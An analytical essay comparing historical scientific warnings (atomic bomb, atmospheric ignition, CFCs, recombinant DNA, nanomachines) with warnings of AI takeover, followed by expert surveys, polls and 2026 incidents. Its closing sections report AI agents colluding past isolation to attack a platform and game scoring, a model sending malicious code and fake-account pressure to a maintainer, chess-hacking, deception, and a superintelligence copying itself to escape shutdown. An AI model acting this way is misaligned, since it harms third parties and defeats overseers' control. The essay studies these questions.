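The warning about carbon dioxide had both a calculable mechanism and an existing cause, and the warning about machine takeover had neither. Comparing only these two therefore cannot show which difference mattered more to the people who heard them. Five other dangers that scientists warned about in the twentieth century help to separate the effect of a known mechanism from that of an existing cause.

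| | Cause already existed | Cause did not yet exist |
|---|---|---|
| Calculable mechanism | Carbon dioxide; chlorofluorocarbons and ozone | The atomic bomb from 1939–40; ignition of the atmosphere by a bomb |
| No calculable mechanism | Recombinant DNA | Machine takeover; the atomic bomb before 1939; self-replicating nanomachines |

The atomic bomb appears twice because physicists learned to calculate its effect several years before anyone built one. Recombinant DNA and nanomachines fit their categories less well than the others. Some of these are not strictly long-range warnings. The bomb came only 12 years after Szilard first thought of a chain reaction, and the biologists of 1974 feared accidents in laboratories that were already operating.

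### Szilard's warnings about a chain reaction

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had recently fled Nazi persecution for England, began to look for a way to release the energy in atomic nuclei. He realised that if some element gave off two neutrons when struck by one, each of the two could strike another nucleus, and the reaction would keep growing. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning of explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. He expected people to find action "premature" until it was too late.

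Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic about the proposal. They suspected Szilard wanted money from the patent, and they thought secrecy was wrong in science. They also thought the chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he was then considering. Szilard could not name an element that would behave as he needed. He was in much the same position as Wiener later was, except that he could say which measurement would settle the question.

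That measurement became possible in January 1939, when news arrived that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them (fission). Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought it unlikely that a splitting nucleus would release enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of such a reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

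By mid-March both had found that each fission released about two neutrons. A chain reaction requires that, on average, at least one of these split another nucleus, and many escape or get absorbed, so it seemed barely possible. Szilard tried to keep the result out of print, but a French group under Frédéric Joliot refused to join him and on 22 April published an estimate of three to four neutrons. That was higher than the true figure of about 2.5, but it convinced many physicists. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and in Germany three physicists wrote to the authorities.

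By April 1939 no one had built a bomb or knew how to, but since 1935 physicists had found an element, uranium, that might sustain a chain reaction, and had estimated how many neutrons each fission released. German troops had also marched into Prague in March, which gave governments a reason to listen to anyone who talked about weapons. But the approach of war does not explain why physicists now thought a chain reaction possible, and it did not persuade them that a bomb was near. Fermi, Bohr and the French physicists still doubted this, reasonably, because they were thinking of a device containing tons of natural uranium.

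### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Early in 1940 two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, considered a bomb of pure uranium-235 instead. This isotope makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, but Niels Bohr had argued that it was the part that splits easily. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, estimated how much of it a bomb would need. Their reasoning runs as follows:

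1. At the density they assumed, a cubic centimetre of the metal contains about 3.8 × 10²² nuclei.
2. They assumed that each nucleus presents a target of 10⁻²³ square centimetres to a passing neutron. A neutron then travels 1 / (3.8 × 10²² × 10⁻²³), or 2.6 centimetres, on average before it splits a nucleus.
3. In a small sphere too many neutrons escape through the surface. If each fission releases 2.3 neutrons, gains and losses balance at a radius of 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres.
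4. A sphere of this size weighs about 600 grams. A larger one explodes.

They also calculated that the number of neutrons in the exploding uranium would grow by a factor of 2.7 every four billionths of a second. At that rate, a single neutron would become as many neutrons as there are atoms in a kilogram of uranium within a quarter of a millionth of a second, before the metal had time to fly apart. They expected a 5-kilogram bomb to equal several thousand tons of dynamite. In a separate summary for officials, Frisch and Peierls gave a more cautious figure of 1,000 tons and added that the blast would probably cover the centre of a big city.

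Nobody had measured how uranium-235 responds to fast neutrons, so Frisch and Peierls argued from theory that almost every collision would cause a fission. *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025) gives the modern critical mass as about 46 kilograms and attributes their error to overestimating the target a nucleus presents to a neutron. Because mass grows with the cube of the radius, a radius about four times too small gave a mass nearly eighty times too small. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), a longer study of the physics, still judges the analysis fundamentally sound.

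The error probably made the warning more credible, because it made a bomb look far easier to build than it was. Frisch and Peierls imagined a plant of 100,000 tubes that would separate 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. Such a plant would have needed six days to supply 600 grams but 15 months to supply 46 kilograms. Other physicists could correct the estimate without discarding the method, and by the summer of 1941 the British committee that took up the memorandum was using a figure of about 11 kilograms.

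Frisch and Peierls admitted that they had no direct experiments to rely on, "since nobody has ever yet built a super bomb". Officials acted on their memorandum anyway. The head of their department passed it to Henry Tizard, a government adviser on air warfare, who asked Thomson to form a committee. Frisch and Peierls could not join the committee because they were refugees. The Bodleian Libraries' *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, 1940, 1978-1995* credits the memorandum with helping to set up both the British and the American bomb projects.

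Albert Einstein had meanwhile signed a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, which Szilard had arranged. Physics World states that this letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. However, MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Katja Grace's study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives her finding that the letter led to a government committee that does not seem to have caused the later acceleration. Weart calls the committee "all but inactive".

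A letter from the most famous scientist in the world achieved less than a calculation by two men whom the authorities distrusted. The letter gave no critical mass and suggested that an atomic bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry. This comparison favours the evidential explanation, but not decisively, because Britain was at war in the spring of 1940 and the United States was not.

The warning did not lead anyone to avoid the danger. Britain and then America built the bomb, partly because they feared that Germany would build it first. Szilard's plan for secrecy succeeded in part, but only after France had fallen. By the summer of 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit had persuaded American journals to hold back sensitive papers on fission. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote that he would have opposed the arrangement six months earlier.

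### Whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller raised a much larger danger. A fission bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would heat more air until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer took a train to discuss this with the physicist Arthur Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton as calling it "the ultimate catastrophe". Nautilus quotes Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, as saying in 1982, "I didn't believe it from the first minute." He had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation.

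Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave the reasons not to worry in a secret 1946 report. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot air would lose, because the reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Each fusion could release up to 17.7 million electronvolts. But hot electrons give off X-rays, which carry energy away because they pass through the surrounding air instead of heating it.

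Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they chose the most dangerous assumption they could defend, that the nuclei react whenever they touch. The energy losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. Just above 100 billion degrees, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but no bomb could bring a large enough volume of air near that temperature. To heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius that far, a bomb would have to split more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium. The first atomic bomb, tested in July 1945, split about one kilogram.

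In *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, Wiescher and Langanke (2024) point out that nobody had measured the relevant reaction before the test, so physicists could not strictly exclude ignition. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to make the measurement, without telling the experimenters the reason for it. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed.

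Here a calculation gave people grounds to reject a warning about something nobody had built. Wiener's critics could not have rejected his warning this way, because they would have needed a list of the unknown quantities and a limit on each to show that the danger fell short even under the worst assumptions.

However, only a few people could check the reasoning, because the report stayed secret until 1979. Time reported that Bethe told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Evidence had settled the matter for the physicists, but the senators and everyone else had to rely on Bethe's standing. The people who judged the risk also wanted to test the bomb, though they did have the physics right.

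### Chlorofluorocarbons and ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans because they are cheap, non-toxic and hardly react with anything. In 1972 the chemist Sherwood Rowland learned that James Lovelock had detected one of them in air samples from England to Antarctica. The amount roughly matched all that industry had ever made. Rowland wondered what would eventually destroy it, and in 1973 Mario Molina, who had just joined his laboratory in California, began to study the question.

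Rowland (2006), in *Stratospheric ozone depletion*, recalls that neither of them had significant experience with the chemistry of the atmosphere. They worked through the ways in which gases normally leave the air. CFCs do not absorb the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere, do not dissolve in rain and do not react with oxygen. They must therefore drift upwards for decades, until at about 30 kilometres strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

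Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together they turn one molecule of ozone (O₃) and one oxygen atom into ordinary oxygen and leave the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can react again. Laboratory measurements showed that at this height a chlorine atom is about 1,000 times more likely to react with ozone than with methane, a reaction that interrupts the chain only temporarily. One chlorine atom can therefore destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. This is how a few parts per billion of CFCs could threaten the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

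Molina and Rowland published the mechanism in Nature in June 1974. They calculated that if emissions continued at the 1972 rate, ozone would eventually fall by 10 per cent or more. When they did this work, nobody had measured any chlorine compound in the stratosphere.

Governments responded quickly. In 1977 the US Congress authorised regulation of any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the stratosphere and endanger health, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs from most spray cans. Both steps came years before anyone had seen ozone disappear. A treaty took longer. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, describes what scientists knew when governments signed it in September 1987. Benedick was the chief American negotiator and had some reason to stress how bold the signers were, but the account is specific:

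| Question | What scientists had observed by September 1987 |
|---|---|
| Were CFCs accumulating in the air? | Yes |
| Was ozone declining over the middle latitudes, where most people live? | No significant decline in thirty years of measurements |
| Was more ultraviolet light reaching the ground? | No; the few existing measurements showed less |
| Was ozone declining anywhere? | Yes, over Antarctica each spring, by about 40 per cent since the 1960s |
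| Were CFCs to blame for the Antarctic loss? | Not yet known; most scientists considered it an anomaly |

About two weeks after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, an Antarctic expedition announced that it had found high levels of chlorine along with the deepest ozone loss so far. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere. Talbot notes in *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* that the treaty needed changes almost at once, because the new data confirmed a causal link that had been uncertain at the signing.

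The theory was also incomplete. Governments had acted on a calculation that was right about the mechanism but underestimated the damage. No model had predicted the Antarctic "ozone hole", which British scientists reported in 1985. Chlorine there had risen from 0.6 to 2 parts per billion with no visible effect on ozone before the losses suddenly began. Molina and Rowland had admitted in 1974 that almost nothing was known about how chlorine reacts on the surfaces of particles. Such reactions on icy clouds in the polar stratosphere turned out to cause the hole.

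It is hard to say how far the ozone hole influenced the treaty. The negotiators knew about it, and a 40 per cent loss of ozone is alarming whatever its cause. The American measures of 1977 and 1978 are better evidence that the calculation persuaded people, since nobody yet knew of the hole.

Social conditions were also favourable. Few companies made CFCs, and spray cans had obvious alternatives. American producers and users announced in September 1986 that they would accept international controls. In Europe, where governments sided with their chemical companies, the same science had less effect. Benedick's delegation once came across an official European instruction typed on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. European and American officials could read the same papers, so the evidence cannot explain this difference. The Europeans may still have believed the theory, since a government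 can accept that a danger is real and still protect an industry.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists responded even faster to a danger that nobody could calculate. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues in California joined pieces of DNA from different sources and put this recombinant DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Paul Berg of Stanford had earlier planned to insert genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Other strains of that bacterium live in the human gut, and Berg had already postponed the experiment after a colleague asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped.

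In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter in Science asking biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would give them genes from animal viruses. Berg and his colleagues conceded that they were judging potential rather than demonstrated risks. For an accident to become a disaster, the bacteria would have to escape, survive outside the laboratory, spread, and make people ill, and no one knew the probability of any of these steps.

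As far as anyone knows, biologists kept to the pause. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the pause with rules that matched precautions to the guessed risk of each experiment. For the riskier ones, researchers had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued binding guidelines for the scientists it funded. Its researchers later put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus itself, and by the end of the 1970s the NIH was relaxing the rules.

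Recombinant DNA is hard to place in the table. Scientists had already made recombinant bacteria, and the tumour viruses existed, but nobody had made the dangerous combinations that the letter described. The case could reasonably go in the same cell as machine takeover. The speed of the response would then be more striking, because people would have acted within months on a danger that was neither calculable nor yet real.

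The response required little sacrifice, though. The people who raised the alarm were the ones who would have to stop, there were few of them, and they lost only months of work. They also had reasons to cooperate other than fear of disease. At Asilomar, lawyers explained who would be liable for an accident, and many participants preferred writing rules themselves to having Congress do it. A biologist could agree to a pause without believing that disaster was likely. James Watson had signed the 1974 letter, but at Asilomar he argued for ending the pause.

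The AI researchers who met at Villa Serbelloni in 1972 were also a small group of specialists without a calculation, and they decided to wait. Berg's group could name particular experiments that laboratories were about to do, but McCarthy and Michie had no comparable experiments to name, because none planned in 1972 could have produced a machine that took control. When a cause exists or is imminent, people have something definite to stop, whether or not they can calculate its effects.

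### Self-replicating nanomachines

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler came closer than Wiener or Good to calculating what an imaginary machine would do. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described assemblers, machines between a few millionths and a few thousandths of a millimetre across that would build things by putting molecules together in chosen places. An assembler could also copy itself. If every assembler made a copy of itself every 1,000 seconds, one would become more than 68 billion in ten hours, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth. People came to call this danger "grey goo".

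The arithmetic is correct, since 36 doublings give 68.7 billion, but it would be equally correct for any object that doubled every 1,000 seconds. Drexler noted that the machines would run out of raw material long before. The calculation leaves out whether such a machine can exist, where it would find energy, and what would stop it.

Drexler addressed the first of these questions in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book of design calculations. One problem was that heat makes small things shake. The typical displacement of a tiny arm is the square root of kT/s, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and s is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would move by about 0.02 nanometres. Bonded carbon atoms are 0.15 nanometres apart, so such an arm could place a molecule accurately enough.

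Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, replied in Scientific American in 2001 that putting a molecule in place does not by itself make it react. When a bond forms, perhaps a dozen nearby atoms move too, and a machine controlling the reaction would need to hold all of them. The machine's fingers are also made of atoms, so there is no room for enough of them, which Smalley called the "fat fingers" problem. Some atoms would also stick to the fingers and could not be released. Smalley concluded that self-replicating assemblers of this kind were impossible.

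In an exchange that Chemical & Engineering News printed in December 2003, Drexler answered that the designs did not use such fingers. The machines would position reactive molecules so that they combined through ordinary chemistry. Drexler pointed to ribosomes, the parts of living cells that assemble proteins, as proof that molecular machines can build things to instructions. Smalley accepted that biology does this, but objected that it works in water and cannot make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon.

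Their dispute resembles the one over machine intelligence. In both, a natural object, the ribosome or the brain, proves that something of the kind is possible, and people disagree about how far engineers can go beyond it. In 2006 the US National Research Council concluded that scientists could make theoretical calculations about systems like Drexler's but could not reliably predict what speeds, error rates or range of reactions the systems would eventually achieve. Drexler had equations for his warning, but the mechanism could not be calculated because the most important inputs were unknown. Frisch and Peierls had also guessed an input, but physicists could soon measure how a known metal responded to neutrons, whereas Drexler needed chemical reactions that nobody had carried out.

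Smalley had other motives too. He had campaigned for federal spending on nanotechnology, and he complained in the 2003 exchange that Drexler and like-minded people had frightened children. That same week, President Bush signed a law authorising about 3.7 billion dollars for the field over four years. Chemists who wanted the money had good reason to avoid talk of grey goo. This may explain why so many treated the argument about fingers as settling the question when it applied to only some of Drexler's designs, though it does not make the argument wrong. Governments did not impose controls on self-replicating machines. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that useful molecular manufacturing would not need such machines and that nobody would build one by accident.

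### Mechanism matters to belief, an existing cause to action

The right-hand column of the table lists only things that did not exist when people warned about them. That alone does not make a warning unbelievable. Experts took the atomic bomb seriously from 1939 and 1940, once they had a neutron count and then a critical mass. The bomb is the most useful case because belief rose as the evidence improved, before any bomb existed in 1945. Calculation also let physicists dismiss the fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. By contrast, the arguments about nanomachines and machine takeover dragged on because neither side could produce a number that the other had to accept.

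However, a calculable mechanism is not enough to make people believe a warning. Arrhenius had one in 1896 and experts rejected it for half a century, while Molina and Rowland influenced American law within three years. By the 1970s chemists had measured the important reactions in the laboratory, whereas Arrhenius had to rely on measurements of radiation from the moon. The cases also differed in more than evidence, because governments were paying for research on the stratosphere in the 1970s, and nobody had paid for research on carbon dioxide in 1900.

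The biologists showed in 1974 that action does not require a calculable mechanism either. They had an experiment they could postpone without losing much. Being able to calculate a danger seems to help settle whether experts believe in it, while having the cause at hand seems to make action possible. On this reading, the fact that nobody had built such a machine was a poor reason to disbelieve Wiener in 1960, though a fair reason for not knowing what to regulate. A better reason for doubt was that nobody could say how large the danger was or what would set it off.

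Seven cases, counting carbon dioxide and machine takeover, are too few to establish this. They also differ in whether a war was on, how many people had to agree, what the remedy cost and who stood to lose money, so several other explanations would fit equally well. All seven are famous and were chosen with hindsight. They leave out warnings that experts ignored and everybody then forgot, some of which may have been based on good calculations.

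Hindsight also affects which row a case goes in. The Frisch–Peierls estimate was wrong by a factor of nearly eighty, and it is easy to call the mechanism calculable now because the bomb worked. Ångström's measurement looked like sound physics in 1900, so someone filling in the table then might have recorded that carbon dioxide could not warm the Earth. A fairer test would collect every warning that scientists published in, say, Nature and Science over several decades. Readers who did not know the outcomes would classify each warning by the evidence its author gave, before anyone compared the classifications with how widely experts had believed the warnings.

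## Whether belief rose once capable machines existed

If people doubted the warning about machine takeover because nobody had built a capable machine, they should have begun to believe it once capable machines appeared. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 gives a rough date for testing this, because the chatbot let anybody talk to such a machine. By late 2023 AI researchers expected powerful machines much sooner than before, but they were hardly more afraid of them. Public fear jumped in 2023, faded, and rose again.

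### What AI researchers answered

Müller and Bostrom (2016) provide a baseline in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, which reports their survey of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked the experts to assume that a machine able to do most human jobs would one day exist, and to say how it would affect humanity in the long run. The experts gave the worst outcome, an existential catastrophe, an average probability of 18 per cent, while the average among those from a list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers was 8 per cent.

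Katja Grace has since surveyed researchers who publish at leading conferences, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. One question asks for the chance that the long-run effect of such machines will be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median answer was 5 per cent in 2016, in the summer of 2022 and in the autumn of 2023, when ChatGPT was almost a year old. In 2022, 48 per cent of researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the 2023 share as 38 per cent. The fall may not reflect a change of opinion, because the 2023 survey covered more conferences.

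In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered another question, about how likely future progress in AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median estimate was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

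*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2022 the same researchers' median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2060, and a year later it was 2047. The new systems led them to expect such machines sooner, but not to think them more dangerous. Nearly half of the computer scientists who answered Michie in 1972 had already called the risk of takeover substantial or worse. The absence of capable machines therefore cannot have been the main reason the typical researcher doubted the warning.

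Newer expert surveys show plenty of worry, but their questions differ from those in earlier surveys. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from late 2025. The experts thought that if people carried on as usual, 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But a catastrophe could be a financial loss of 100 billion dollars, which is far short of extinction. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. They could want this for many reasons besides the risk of AI takeover.

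The answer depends as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard University, the audience answered a version of Grace's question and gave a median of about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure. People who worry about extinction are more likely to attend an event about it. As late as November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared the answers 241 AI models gave to Grace's question with those the researchers had given in 2023.

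### Hinton and the statement of 2023

Some famous researchers did change their minds about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI, announced in May 2023 that he was leaving Google. Swoboda and colleagues report that he left mainly to be free to criticise the company.

Hinton explained his change of view to MIT Technology Review that month, in *Geoffrey Hinton tells us why he's now scared of the tech he helped build*. He had long assumed that the brain learned better than any artificial network. But the largest language models had at most about a trillion connections, against roughly a hundred trillion in a brain, and still contained far more knowledge than any one person. He thought their way of learning might be better. Digital systems can also share what they learn, so if 10,000 copies of a program each learn something different, every copy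 can have all of it at once.

Both reasons are evidence that machines can surpass people, and Hinton could not have had either before large models existed. Neither is evidence of what the machines will try to do. On that question he relied on an argument someone could have made in 1960: more energy helps with almost any task, so machines that set their own intermediate goals may try to get more of it.

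Later that month hundreds of researchers, executives and others signed a statement that ranked extinction by AI with pandemics and nuclear war and called for making its prevention "a global priority". The statement gave no mechanism, probability or date. It is good evidence of how many prominent people took the warning seriously, but the signatures were the only new reason it gave readers to do the same.

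The signatories and their critics continued to disagree widely about the risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranging from less than 0.01 per cent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 per cent (Roman Yampolskiy), with Hinton at 10 to 20 per cent.

A second wave of warnings came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports the estimates other researchers then gave. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50 per cent, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulated AI or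 coordinated a slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

### What the public answered

The polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned. Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked a milder question, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The table gives the share of Americans who were very or somewhat concerned in YouGov's polls and the share who were more concerned than excited in Pew's.

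| Date | AI will end the human race (YouGov) | AI in daily life (Pew) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | | 37% |
| December 2022 | | 38% |
| April 2023 | 46% | |
| August 2023 | | 52% |
| November 2023 | 43% | |
| August 2024 | | 51% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | |
| March 2025 | 37% | |
| June 2025 | 43% | 50% |
| June 2026 | | 52% |

The figure for November 2023 comes from a later YouGov poll, and the one for the end of 2024 comes from MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) reported the increase from March to June 2025. Its June sample had a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March sample had a similar margin, the margin for the difference is about 5.7 points, so a rise of 6 points is only just outside that margin.

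In 2026 pollsters found more fear, though they worded their questions differently. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June, in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. In September, 63 per cent of Americans feared that AI could end humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). At the end of that month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". People can more easily agree that AI could potentially threaten survival than that it will probably cause extinction, so these polls do not show that fear nearly tripled over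 the summer.

Some of this fear is about people misusing AI rather than AI taking over. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own.

### What machines did in 2026

Until recently, evidence that AI systems would act against their makers' wishes came mostly from laboratory scenarios, but two incidents in July 2026 affected real targets.

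The larger one happened during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating computers) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

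The other incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. During a test with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, though, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

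These incidents are most directly relevant to the premise that a machine may pursue a goal its makers did not intend. Samuel had to stop his checkers program from making its scores match perfectly by valuing something useless. The OpenAI agents also targeted the scoring instead of doing only what the evaluation was meant to measure, but unlike his program, they could act on computers outside the test.

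Wiener did not explain why a machine that understood what its owner wanted would still do something else, and the institute's replay also helps with that question. Claude Mythos 5 could state that the attack was harmful and still carried it out. Whatever the cause, a machine that can describe what people want will not necessarily act on it.

The evidence is weaker for the premise that machines may act too fast for people to correct them. OpenAI failed to control the agents when it tried to isolate them, but METR's findings do not show that speed was the reason. The incidents also add little evidence that machines can surpass people beyond what mathematicians had already seen by October 2026, when OpenAI published a large collection of AI-written results.

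Neither incident supports the conclusion that machines may take control of human affairs. METR could examine what the agents had done, and the institute could rerun its model under different conditions, so people were still in charge of both systems. Nothing in either account suggests that a model was trying to gain lasting power.

How much an incident should change someone's mind depends on how surprising it would be if the warning were wrong. If a person gives the warning a 10 per cent chance of being right, and an incident like this is twice as likely when the warning is right as when it is wrong, the chance should rise to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or 18 per cent. If the incident is only 1.2 times as likely, because careless testing would produce such incidents anyway, the chance should rise to just under 12 per cent. Two reasonable people can therefore accept every fact about July 2026 and change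 their minds by very different amounts.

### Whether researchers read too much into behaviour

A year before these incidents, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, criticised studies of AI "scheming", meaning that a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers do not want. The paper compares these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, researchers treated such moments as sentences. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee signed, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

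Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in the AI studies:

- Some famous evidence is anecdotal. People often repeat that GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out computers. They seldom add that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the web browser for the model.
- Many studies lack a proper comparison. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers and it did, which may show only that models follow instructions.
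- Researchers seldom say beforehand what would count as scheming. A model that wavers between two contradictory orders sounds alarming if one order is to shut down, but nobody would worry if the orders were to recommend two different desserts.
- The language goes beyond the findings. A model that plays a blackmailer in an invented office may be like an actor, whose roles say little about how the actor behaves at home.

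The criticism applies more to some results than to others. Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's model o3 did hack a chess program, because it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of its games. They also say they do not dismiss the risk and want better methods because it may be serious.

The July incidents avoid some of these faults. The software project was real, METR counted how many agents took part, and the institute changed one detail at a time to see whether it mattered, as Summerfield and colleagues had recommended. But both incidents occurred in cybersecurity tests, where attacking a system is normally part of the task, so the models may have been following instructions too eagerly. That explanation is less reassuring than it sounds, because the broom in Wiener's example of the apprentice caused trouble in the same way.

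Independent checking is still rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) is a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. None of the ten cited an outside replication or audit of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. The sample was very small and coded by one person, so the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent.

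### Three popular arguments against worrying

Critics of the takeover warning have mostly written for newspapers and blogs, so Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed three of the critics' arguments and tested each step.

The distraction argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation, and benefits technology companies. Swoboda and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this. American politicians passed rules on deepfakes during the debate about extinction, and interest in AI ethics held steady or grew. The argument also concerns the effects of discussing the danger, not whether the danger is real.

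The argument from human frailty is that AI is dangerous only when people are careless or malicious, so the remedy is to correct those familiar faults. Both July incidents give it some support, since people chose to give the models internet access or failed to isolate them. Swoboda and colleagues answer that if every mistake counts as frailty, the claim is true of all technology and gives no guidance. Preventing the relevant mistakes would still require studying how a takeover could happen.

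The checkpoints argument is that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous machine. They could decline to build it, keep it away from weapons, or turn it off. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice and switch the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would foresee this and copy itself elsewhere, or make itself too useful to switch off. This reply assumes a machine better than people at nearly everything, which comes close to assuming that people would lose. Their point about earlier checkpoints is stronger because it rests on an actual event. When the Future of Life Institute, where one of the group works, called for a six-month pause in March 2023, no leading AI company joined.

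The incident at OpenAI is also evidence against relying on checkpoints. Isolating the agents was a checkpoint, and it failed even though they were far short of a superintelligence. But people did notice afterwards, as Schmidt expected.

LeCun makes a related case on the Lex Fridman podcast, in the arguments that Koçak and colleagues analysed. He expects each person to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AIs, much as a filter blocks spam, and says earlier breakthroughs have always led to countermeasures. That could work against many separate attackers, but it would work less well if the defending assistants shared a fault with the attacking machines, or cooperated with them as the agents in July cooperated with one another.

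### Whether extinction is still speculative

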